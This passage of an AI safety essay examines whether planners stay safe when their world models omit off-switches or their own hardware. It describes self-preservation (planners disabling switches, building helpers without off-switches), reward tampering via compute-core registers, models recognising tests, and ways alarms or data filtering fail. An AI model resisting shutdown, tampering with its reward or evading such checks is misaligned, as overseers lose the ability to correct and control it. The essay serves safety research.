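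AlphaEvolve was therefore improving the computing infrastructure it ran on, but its search didn't need to represent that fact. It tested the scheduling rules in a simulator on records of past workloads, so no candidate rule could score higher by keeping a real server switched on. The language model inside AlphaEvolve was presumably trained on a lot of text about data centres and Gemini. In the terms used earlier, that knowledge is unconsulted rather than absent, and the design of the tests keeps it out of the result.

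That protection disappears if a planner manages the live system. Suppose a data centre has 100 racks of servers that each finish one job an hour, the planner runs on rack 12, and its goal is to finish as many jobs as possible. As with the machine in hall 4, this gives the planner a reason to keep rack 12 on, even if nothing in the model marks it as the planner's own. Cutting the link between rack 12 and the planner's ability to act doesn't remove this reason, because shutting the rack down would still mean fewer finished jobs. The designers would need something like a path-specific objective to stop the planner from gaining by influencing the operators' maintenance decisions.

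AI systems are doing more research work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though the company's own models made the ratings and people supervise the work. An AI system that runs experiments on a company's computers has to deal with jobs that people cancel, limits on its computing budget and colleagues who review its code. It would be a poor researcher if its world model left out all of these. For this kind of work, the objection from usefulness succeeds against leaving the overseers out, so designers can only change how the planner uses what it knows.

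### Whether the limits can hold for hard problems

People might be able to get most of what they want from AI while limiting it to subjects like bridges and proteins. Yudkowsky, who came up with domaining, argued about this with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a series of online conversations in September 2021.

They came closest to agreeing about theorem proving. Yudkowsky thought someone could plausibly build a superhuman theorem prover whose search never reflected on itself. He said he would switch to that plan at once if a machine-checked proof were enough to save the world, but he knew of no proof that would be. He expected the first developers of very powerful AI to have three months to two years before others built a version that destroyed the world, and he thought preventing this would take a system that could reason about the physical world.

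Ngo thought science was closer to mathematics than Yudkowsky did. He saw modelling the real world as a matter of degree, with physics equations at one end and people running around in physical bodies at the other. He thought a system might solve scientific problems with very little awareness of being an AI or of being in training. Self-modelling is built deeply into almost every organism, but Ngo expected it to be very hard for an AI to develop unless training pushed strongly in that direction. He compared this to memory, since a system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might analyse the results very well and still lose track of what it was doing after a month.

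Yudkowsky replied with an example about cars. Training a system to drive red cars very well also gives it the ability to drive blue ones, because whatever training finds for red cars will work for blue ones too. Similarly, a system might never think about itself while doing science and still be very close to being able to. He distinguished the question of whether a system must model itself to do science from the question of whether training would produce a system that could easily start modeling itself, especially if that helped even slightly. Someone who answers no to the first question can still be very worried about the second.

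Yudkowsky also doubted that limits on memory would hold by themselves. As he recalled, a language model called Transformer-XL was trained to attend to about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could use about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. He said Yudkowsky's side had a bias as well, since people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that anything able to see could also hear.

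Yudkowsky conceded that a system which only analyses data it had no part in collecting is probably less dangerous than one that designs its own experiments, since designing an experiment means working out what an action will do to the world. By this distinction, a system that predicts protein structures from existing records is probably safer than an automated laboratory. But he couldn't think of any use for the safer kind that would be enough. He still expected any workable plan to consist almost entirely of keeping the system from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need, with a little carefully controlled thinking about one it did need.

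Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, joined the discussion that November and was more hopeful about partial measures. He thought many of them wouldn't solve the problem but would raise the level of capability at which it became fatal, perhaps by enough that systems below that level could help with safety research. Yudkowsky asked him to describe concretely what such a system would do. Yudkowsky thought that reviewing the literature was safe but far too weak, and that it was contradictory to ask for safety research strong enough to matter from a system too weak to be dangerous.

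Ngo's argument depends on training that gives a system little reason to learn about itself. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, meets that condition, and biologists use it widely. The systems that now carry out research at AI companies don't meet it. Their developers start from language models trained on text about computers, AI companies and off-switches, then train them further on long tasks whose results depend on those things.

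## Whether a learning system works out what was left out

According to one argument, omissions fail as capability grows because the remaining data contain traces of whatever the designers removed, and a better learner needs fewer traces to work out the missing part. For example, if the developers of a language model deleted every document about AI companies and off-switches from its training text, the rest would still describe machines, electricity and people who stop things they don't like.

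### What a trace is worth

In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity receives a slow series of signals from outside its universe, works out a great deal about the outside from very few of them, and realises that it lives in someone else's computer. The people in the story stand for an AI that thinks much faster than its makers. Yudkowsky also claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned against relying on limits to an AI's information. He thought a sufficiently advanced mind might learn a lot, even without a library, from the design choices in its own source code and the physical characteristics of its circuits.

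Suppose the factory has an inspection one day in three. The operators press the machine's switch on 90% of inspection days and never on other days, so they press it on 30% of days overall. The machine's records include the inspection timetable and the daily output, but its world model has no switch. It predicts a 30% chance of a stoppage each day, whether or not there is an inspection.

A forecast's error can be measured as log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to what the records show happened. Confident, correct forecasts therefore have small errors. Forecasting a 30% chance every day that production stops gives an average error of 0.88 bits a day. Adding the rule "production stops on nine inspection days in ten, and never on other days" to the model cuts that by about 0.72 bits, to 0.16.

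A learner that prefers simple models will add the rule once the total saving exceeds the number of bits needed to write the rule down. If the learner has to build the ideas of an inspection and a stoppage from scratch, the rule might take 200 bits, and the saving would exceed that after 276 days. If it already has those ideas, the rule might take only 20 bits, and 28 days of traces would be enough.

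The new rule improves the forecast only because the operators press the switch in a pattern that shows up in the records. If they pressed it on a random 30% of days, a 30% forecast every day would already be the best possible one. If nobody pressed it during training, the records would contain no trace of it. The new rule also predicts only when production will stop. To learn that disabling the switch would keep production going, the machine would need records of some days when the switch was broken, or enough general knowledge of machinery to guess.

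A planner may disable a switch even if it only suspects that the switch exists. Suppose its model assigns probability *s* to there being a working switch, which the operators would press with probability 0.3 after step 3. In the ten-step job, leaving the switch alone scores 10 − 2.1*s* and disabling it scores 9, so the planner disables it only if *s* is above 48%. In the 100-step job, leaving it alone scores 100 − 29.1*s* and disabling it scores 99, so a probability of 3.5% is enough. Designers who rely on ignorance for long jobs therefore need a planner that doesn't consider the possibility of a switch at all, which is hard to ensure if the planner is good at thinking of possibilities.

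### A city that no document names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact that their training data never states. They gave five well-known cities made-up names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between one of these cities and another city, given its real name, at least 2,000 km away. The statements never said which cities the made-up names stood for. After about 5,000 examples per city, the model correctly named the city 56% of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions about local food, with wrong answers taken from neighbouring countries, it put 57% probability on the right dish.

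The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing. The model had therefore probably worked out the cities during training, where nobody could read the inference. That is a problem for overseers who rely on reading a model's reasoning to find out what it knows.

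In another task, the models saw the results of single coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The researchers could use the probabilities a model gave to tell which of the two coins it had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. A factory planner that had to estimate how often its shifts end early would face a similar problem.

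In the hardest task, the training examples came from two arithmetic functions, with no names to tell them apart. The models did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than chance. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on, which fits the claim that capability helps. But Treutlein and colleagues caution that OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently.

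Better learners have a lot of room to improve on these results. Exact distances from three known cities determine a point on the globe, as long as the three don't lie on one great circle, and a few more distances would average out the small errors that the researchers added. GPT-3.5 had thousands of examples, more than enough to identify the city, and still got it wrong almost half the time.

But the experiment was easier than ordinary training. The models had only one thing to learn, and knowing where City 50337 was helped with every example about it. In a real training set, hints about a hidden fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences, and each hint would improve prediction only slightly. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety.

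GPT-3.5 had also already been trained on many texts about Paris, so it had to connect a new label to a familiar city. In the terms used for omissions, Paris was unmarked, not absent. The result bears most directly on Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, whose own machine is unmarked in the same way. It is weaker evidence about a model whose training data never mentioned computers. The task with single functions is a little closer to that case, since some models could state rules as unusual as "add 883", but they could already add.

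In some experiments the hidden fact is about the model itself. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which language models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked, although the training examples only displayed it. In the same way, a model trained to accept shutdowns could learn that it accepts them, and therefore that shutdowns happen.

### Removing a subject from the training data

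O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) show in *Deep Ignorance* that some omissions last. They trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). For some models, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the total, while a milder version used a small language model to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

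Measuring what a model doesn't know was difficult, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance on it. In other subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one.

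The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. After 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models still lagged well behind the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training to suppress what a model has already learned, usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, but the same articles didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

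However, the filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when attackers both trained the model further and put the answer in the prompt.

This result is more worrying for a planner at work. The coffee robot's equivalent of a prompt is what its cameras show and its users tell it, which will at some point include a red button marked "emergency stop". Filtering the robot's training text doesn't stop it from seeing the button. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that good data for restoring the missing knowledge may be expensive, since the existing dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A robot that keeps learning on the job would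 collect data about shutdowns without that expense.

One hypothesis is that filtering works for precise scientific facts because they appear in a small share of documents, but works less well for broad tendencies, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests, because these can emerge from almost any text. Researchers have also found that filtering out toxic writing sometimes made models easier to misuse. The existence of off-switches is a fact, but a common one. Appliance manuals, accident reports and detective stories all mention cutting the power, and a model that knows a machine needs electricity could easily infer that cutting the power stops it. A filter that caught all of this would have to remove much more than 9% of the text.

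Designers could try replacing the missing facts with false ones, for example by training a model on documents in which nobody can turn machines off. O'Brien and colleagues tried the equivalent for biology and used a language model to introduce errors into the scientific papers. Adding the false papers to the training data did no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the real subject. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough vocabulary to guess well. False manuals about switches could likewise draw a model's attention to switches.

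These results are limited evidence because they come from one size of model. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on the standard test, and they leave open how filtering works in much larger models.

### Removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to text about AI, using the unfiltered model from the biology experiments for comparison. Their filter flagged documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, such as the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of training and 7.9% in the next, but the model still had a basic idea of what AI is.

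They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option always offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. On scenarios based on articles and podcasts, the unfiltered model chose the bad option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On scenarios based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

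Removing the text helped, but the tests told each model that it was an AI assistant and described both options to it. The results show how a model expects an AI assistant to behave once someone has explained the situation, but not whether the filtered model would have found out for itself that it was an AI or that anyone could shut it down.

Adding text worked much better than removing it. Tice and colleagues generated millions of documents in which AIs face a similar choice and behave well, and made these about 1% of the training data. The rate of bad choices fell to 9% on the first set of scenarios and 6% on the second, which the new documents were not written to match. Using the filter as well worked about as well as using the documents alone. After further training as a chat assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents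 chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model without them.

Developers who trust these results have little reason to leave AI out of the training data. They can teach the model what AIs are and add examples of good ones, which is cheaper and doesn't require keeping the model ignorant. Choosing well in a two-option question is a long way from leaving a real switch alone, but that objection applies equally to the gains from filtering.

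### Models trained on old books

A more thorough way to leave out computers is to use only text from before anyone built them. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a similar project for Polish and lists several more, such as Ranke-4B, whose versions have training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Most of these projects are meant for research on history, forecasting or how language models generalize, not for making planners safe, but they show how hard it is to keep a subject out of training data.

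Later facts got in anyway. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The larger version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some old books have modern introductions or footnotes, and some modern books are misdated. Software that uses AI to transcribe scanned pages can also insert modern facts.

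Luo and colleagues measured the leaks by asking such models about 1,744 historical events from before and after the models' cutoff dates. The table shows how often each model, after training to follow instructions, could give a correct detail that was not in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends in | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
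| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

If the model also has to give the right year, the share of later events drops to 0.1% or less for all of them. A few of the successes under the looser test may be good guesses, since the question describes the event. The filters worked well by most standards, but a designer hiding an off-switch needs to keep out one particular fact, and a rate of nine events in a thousand gives little assurance that it will stay out.

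Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to volumes in long-running series, which the library catalogue had dated by the year the series began. Such mistakes are easy to make with billions of words, and the researchers expect these problems to get worse with larger collections of text.

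The models that remembered most about the past also leaked most. One reason is that a model reveals that it read something it shouldn't have only if it can recall it. A weak model's ignorance is therefore poor evidence that its training data are clean, because a stronger model trained on the same data might recall what the weak one missed. A more capable model can learn what was meant to be left out this way without having to infer it.

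An off-switch is more like an invention, which a good enough engineer might think of unaided, than like the founding of Czechoslovakia, which nobody could deduce from general principles. Levine and colleagues want to test whether models can arrive at inventions made after their training cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer that Turing described in 1936. So far they have run an easier test, in which they showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems.

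The old-text models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, and every correct solution was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The success rate rose slowly with model size. These models could pick up a little programming from example programs, but that is much easier than working out in advance that computers could exist.

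A planner trained only on text available in 1930 would lack the word "software", but it would have most of the ideas it needed to plan for someone cutting its power. Factories already had electric switches, and *Frankenstein*, in which a made creature turns on its maker, was more than a century old.

Keeping modern knowledge out also makes a model much less capable. TypewriterLM answered 43% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with little more than half as many parameters. Poor scans and the small supply of old text account for some of the gap. Levine and colleagues found that training on uncleaned scanned text produced only 30% as much learning per unit of computing as training on human transcriptions.

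Turning such a model into an assistant creates another leak. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to rate talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they concede that this shapes its behaviour in modern ways. An earlier version wrote in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided most of the problem by accepting only answers made of words from an old source text, plus a few common words such as "the". For a planner, an omission would be most at risk during assistant training, because teaching a model to serve its users shows it that it has users.

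### Models that know what they are

Developers of leading systems don't try to keep them ignorant in this way. They train a model to introduce itself as an AI, often tell it its name and maker, and give it written instructions about its situation. Grey and Segerie (2025) suggest in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the same growth in data and computing that makes models better at coding might give them situational awareness. Measurements broadly support this, although they don't separate what a model inferred from what it was told.

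For the first broad benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset, Laine and colleagues (2024) asked 16 language models more than 13,000 questions. The questions tested, among other things, whether a model could recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, and tell a test from real use. Every model beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of people on some tasks. Models trained as chat assistants did better than the same models before that training, although they did no better on general knowledge. This suggests that much of the models' self-knowledge came from being told about themselves.

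Tests of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, are more relevant to omission. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that such awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Later in 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents under test had tried to find out how they were being scored.

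Testers normally want a test to look like real use, so a model that recognises a test has worked out something the testers were trying to hide. It does this from clues such as a contrived story or a suspiciously convenient temptation. This is the best evidence from current systems that more training makes a hidden fact easier to find. The same skill would be a problem for anyone training agents in a simulated world and assuming they won't notice it is simulated.

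Still, these models were trained on a great deal of text about AI, including many descriptions of how researchers test it. They recognise a test the way GPT-3.5 recognised Paris, by matching clues to something they already know. Nobody has shown that a model trained without such text would suspect a test. Researchers also usually measure this awareness by looking for remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning. A rise in such remarks may partly mean that the model writes down more of its reasoning, and a model that makes no such remarks may still have recognised the test.

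These results count against designs whose safety depends on the planner not knowing something. They matter much less for Holtman's planner, which plans in a world where pressing its stop button has no effect, so it may know all about the button.

### Self-knowledge that no text contains

Even perfect control over the training data might not be enough, because a system could learn about itself from its own workings. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in language models. It defines introspection as a model correctly reporting a fact about itself that a stronger model can't report, even when trained on the same data. A model that reports being GPT-4o probably isn't introspecting, because its developers are likely to have put that fact in its training examples or its prompt.

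The researchers asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether the second letter of their answer to a prompt would be an "o", or whether they would choose the option that made more money. Each model had to predict without first writing out its answer to the prompt. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as good as always guessing the most common reply. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it reached 49.4% on kinds of prompt it hadn't trained on.

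To check whether the model's self-predictions came from the examples alone, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, and it did worse. Llama 70B, for example, predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no new examples of self-prediction, and its predictions shifted to match the new behaviour. One explanation is that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about.

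The models couldn't predict features of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help them with related tasks, including tests of self-awareness and coordinating with copies of themselves.

The facts in the introspection experiments are all about what the model would answer. A model can work out its own response to a prompt and notice the second letter, but nothing in that calculation depends on who can turn off the computer. Bostrom suggested that a mind could learn about the world from the physical characteristics of its circuits, but that would require the hardware to affect the calculation somehow, such as through the timing bug that *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* mentions. The experiments found no such effect.

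Knowledge of its own answers could still help a system find itself in the news. Suppose the self-unaware oracle reads about the questions that 1,000 AI projects, including its own, have answered in public, and compares each published answer with the one it would give. If another project would give the same answer as the oracle one time in ten, then after three questions only about one of the other 999 will still match, and the oracle could identify itself with about 50% confidence. After five questions, it would be about 99% sure. As with the distances to City 50337, each answer reveals little, but a few together are enough to identify the source. To prevent this, Byrnes's software barrier between the system's own processing and its facts about the world would have to stop the part that reads the news from finding out what the oracle would have answered.

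## Damage that the model cannot foresee

Even if the planner never works out that it runs on a computer or that people can stop it, its plans still happen in a building that contains both. The factory machine lost its switch as a side effect of stripping the cable for copper, and it could ruin its own computer in the same way. If the model leaves out the computer, a plan that diverts the hall's cooling water doesn't score lower for overheating it, and the same is true of a plan that fills the control room with fumes when the model leaves out the operators.

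### An agent that can't predict its own end

The clearest example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised rational agent, which is not part of the world it models. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It predicts observations and rewards by Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computer program that could be producing them. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and programs that predicted the past badly lose weight. For each possible action, AIXI averages the future reward it could earn across the remaining programs, according to their weights, and it takes the action with the highest average. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but no computer can carry out the calculation exactly.

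One of these programs might simulate the robot that AIXI controls, down to its transistors, and an anvil falling on it. But the program only supplies AIXI's next observation, and AIXI's calculation assumes that it will keep choosing actions by the same formula whatever it observes. The programs don't simulate that calculation, so none of them can represent the anvil ending it. AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, which is why researchers call this the anvil problem.

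Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* discusses what AIXI would expect to see after an anvil crushed its hardware. It might expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If its camera lens had sometimes been dirty, it might even expect a clearer view without the camera. Some of the programs AIXI uses to forecast its future predict only zero reward after the anvil falls, and AIXI would leave the anvil alone if it gave them enough weight. But its experience may give it no reason to prefer them.

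Engineers could try to supply that experience by holding a magnet to one of the robot's fuses, letting AIXI see its arm slow down, and cutting its reward whenever it started to lift the anvil. AIXI generalises extremely well, so after eight hazards that lowered its reward, it should expect a ninth to do the same. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers punish rather than what would destroy it, so it would have no reason to fear a threat the trainers hadn't noticed. It would also learn that punishment depends on somebody being near the button, and might explore the cliff edge when nobody was.

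A stranger proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger is doubtful, because this false belief could lead to others, or AIXI could find evidence against it and go back to experimenting with anvils.

A wrong theory of oneself need not be fatal. People who believed in immaterial souls mostly avoided deadly risks, but they could also watch others die and conclude that the same could happen to them. AIXI can't make this inference because it can't recognise another system as being like itself. It considers only worlds whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and AIXI's own calculation is harder than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true world may not be among those the first one considers.

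### Putting the agent's actions into the world

An obvious repair is to make AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses this version, called joint AIXI. Joint AIXI treats actions and observations as one sequence and looks for programs that explain all of it.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on about the simplest world possible, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule because a short program describes it. But Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns the rule properly. Its errors keep adding up, so the total probability it gives to the true sequence of rewards shrinks to zero. This happens because joint AIXI also weights programs by how well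 they predict the actions, so a program that predicts the rewards correctly can still lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

This result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and the sequence must be one that no computer could generate. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave well when choosing its own actions. They also prove that it can learn any deterministic world, whatever the actions, if its predictions are rescaled at every step to add up to 1. They leave open whether this also works in worlds with randomness.

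The paper proves that an agent can get worse at predicting a simple world when its designers treat its actions as part of that world. It doesn't prove that AIXI would drop the anvil, but it shows that the details matter when trying to fix the anvil problem by putting the agent back into its model.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer another repair, reflective AIXI. It lets the agent's hypotheses include programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about these same programs. The agent can then include itself among the possibilities it considers, and computers can approximate such an agent. But the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

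Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went further and defined intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. In the most extreme version, the agent is some of the bits in the environment's memory. An anvil could destroy that agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a definition with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Reading a gap in the forecast as a risk of death

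AIXI may avoid death without having any explicit concept of it. Some of the programs it uses for prediction stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. The paper proves that a reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero.

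Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The agent counts the first reward at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action then scores 1, and always choosing the risky one scores 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the designers subtract 3 from every reward, the scores become −2 and −1/3, and the agent takes the risk. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best. It does here because death still counts as zero, which is now better than staying alive. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its world and receives only negative rewards will seek certain death if it can.

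The estimate of the risk is also unreliable. An agent only has records of steps it survived, so its confidence in its survival grows. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual history approaches zero, whatever the true risk. AIXI can still expect to die from an action it has never tried, which might keep it away from the anvil. But it would come to underestimate the danger of a machine that has a small chance of catching fire every day.

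The missing probability may have nothing to do with real danger. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death. They think interpreting it as ignorance is just as natural, because a program that stops producing output has only stopped making predictions.

### Clearing away the computer

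Holtman describes a version of the anvil problem in planners that people could build, where the planner has a motive for the damaging action. Suppose a planner's job is to make paperclips, and a sensor counts them. The sensor sends the count to input registers in the planner's compute core, the computer on which it runs. These registers are small storage slots for incoming signals, and the reward is the number in them.

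If the world model is accurate enough to include the core, the planner can raise its predicted reward by making paperclips, altering the sensor, or reaching into the core and writing a bigger number into the input registers. The model takes the predicted actions directly from the plan, so they continue even if the simulated core stops working. The planner is therefore mostly indifferent to the atoms between the input and output registers. It might move some of them to reach the input registers, and the real core would then crash or lose its safety software.

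A learned model may include details of the core even if its designers didn't intend it to. Holtman notes that his usual test for a good predictor doesn't prevent this. The learning system could piece the details together from what its sensors observe or from design documents on the internet. Whether it does, and how accurately, depends on the system.

Holtman proposes several defences, one of which is to cap the reward. Without a cap, the planner has an incentive to write an astronomically large number into the registers, as it did with the input terminal. With a cap of, say, 5,000 paperclips per step, nothing it writes there can bring a larger reward than that. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the most it can ever expect in total is 5,000 × 100 = 500,000. Because the cap has to stay suitable for the planner's whole life, Holtman would let people update it through the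 input terminal.

Next, he would protect the core and the paperclip counter with the alarmed zones described earlier. The most the planner can expect to earn here is 500,000, and he sets the fine for a breach at 200 times that, or 100 million. If the planner finds a way to tamper that has a 99% chance of going undetected, the expected fine is 1% of 100 million, or 1 million. That is more than tampering could gain, so the planner leaves the core alone.

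Penalties don't prevent random exploration, so Holtman proposes switching off random actions during a breach. He also proposes protecting the sensor signals with strong encryption, since otherwise the planner could tamper with the cables instead.

Holtman suggests a third protected zone as a trap that could catch a planner able to evade the alarms. A button inside gives a larger reward than all the paperclips the planner could ever make. The penalty for a detected breach of this zone is larger than that reward but smaller than the penalties around the core. A planner that finds an easy way past the alarms should therefore use it on the trap first, and pressing the button stops the real planner. The planner has no reason to prevent this, because in its planning world the button gives the reward without stopping it.

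In this last design, the planner has to know about the alarms, the fines and the prize, but its planning world has to leave out what the button does to it. The alarms around the core will deter a breach only if the planner's model predicts that entering the zone triggers an alarm and that the signal reaches the core. If the model left out the core entirely, the planner would have no reason to reach for the core's registers, but, as with the omitted switch, the designers would have nothing to attach a fine to.

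As a compromise, a designer could include the zone and the fine in the model but leave out what is inside the zone. That would stop the planner from driving a trolley into the computer, but not from diverting the cooling water, because the model wouldn't contain anything that needs cooling. The designer would have to list every way of damaging the core from a distance, or let the model include what the core needs.

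Holtman also considers making the model inaccurate on purpose. If designers can read the model as a list of objects, they could add a strong barrier around the core, even though the factory has none, so that the planner expects tampering to be harder than it is. They could give the people in the model powerful weapons or allies, to make the planner less likely to start a fight over resources. Or they could delete weapons that people really have, so that the planner doesn't prepare for them. Holtman describes a stop button as an invisible weapon of this kind.

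Hiding people's weapons from the planner might make people more likely to win a fight, but also more likely to have to fight. A planner that underestimates them may start a fight that a better-informed planner would have avoided. Giving the modelled people extra strength makes a fight less likely, although Holtman warns that this might increase the danger if the planner has an input terminal.

### Machines that the planner builds

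Protecting the core stops a planner from making itself more intelligent by modifying its own computer. Even if that protection is perfect, the planner can still build a second system that reasons better, which Holtman calls the sub-agent problem.

The power limit in Holtman's interlock agent helps with this to some extent. The limit applies to expected reward, which includes whatever the planner's helpers would contribute. If the planner and its future helper would together be too powerful, the interlock stops the planner before it finishes building the helper. The danger remains if they pass the limit only after the helper has started working, because the interlock then stops the planner but the helper carries on.

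The planner already had no reason to give a helper an off-switch, and it may also have a reason to leave one out. Suppose the factory planner can build a helper that makes 1 unit per step for 10 steps. The planner's model leaves out its own off-switch, but it covers other machines and correctly predicts a 0.3 probability that the operators would switch the helper off after step 3. A helper with a switch is then worth 7.9 units and one without a switch is worth 10. The planner gains 2.1 units by building the helper without a switch, before counting the resources saved by not fitting one.

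The planner would have similar reasons to give the helper an accurate self-model. A helper that protects its own hardware makes more units than one that drops an anvil on it. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that if AIXI were building agents to work in its world, it would soon learn not to build ones that think as it does. A planner with a carefully limited model might therefore build helpers without those limits because they work better.

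A designer could forbid the planner to build other planners, but would then have to define "planner". The definition could also cover delivery-scheduling software, which compares possible plans and picks the best, and which the factory may need. The designer could also extend the cut, so that the planner expects the helper to keep working after someone presses its switch. That removes the planner's reason to leave out the switch but gives it no reason to include one. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent in an emergency unsolved.

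### Plans that are dangerous in themselves

Suppose the planner can only print a plan, and people decide whether to carry it out. The planner then has no opportunity to damage its own core, and if its world model leaves out its hardware and off-switch, it has no reason to mention them. But what people build from the plan can still harm those people, as the drug planner's formula could.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, paraphrases a conversation in which John Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve gathering resources and include something that chooses its actions by their results. Most ways of gathering resources are bad for people, because specifying what people value takes far more information than specifying a search for whatever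 works.

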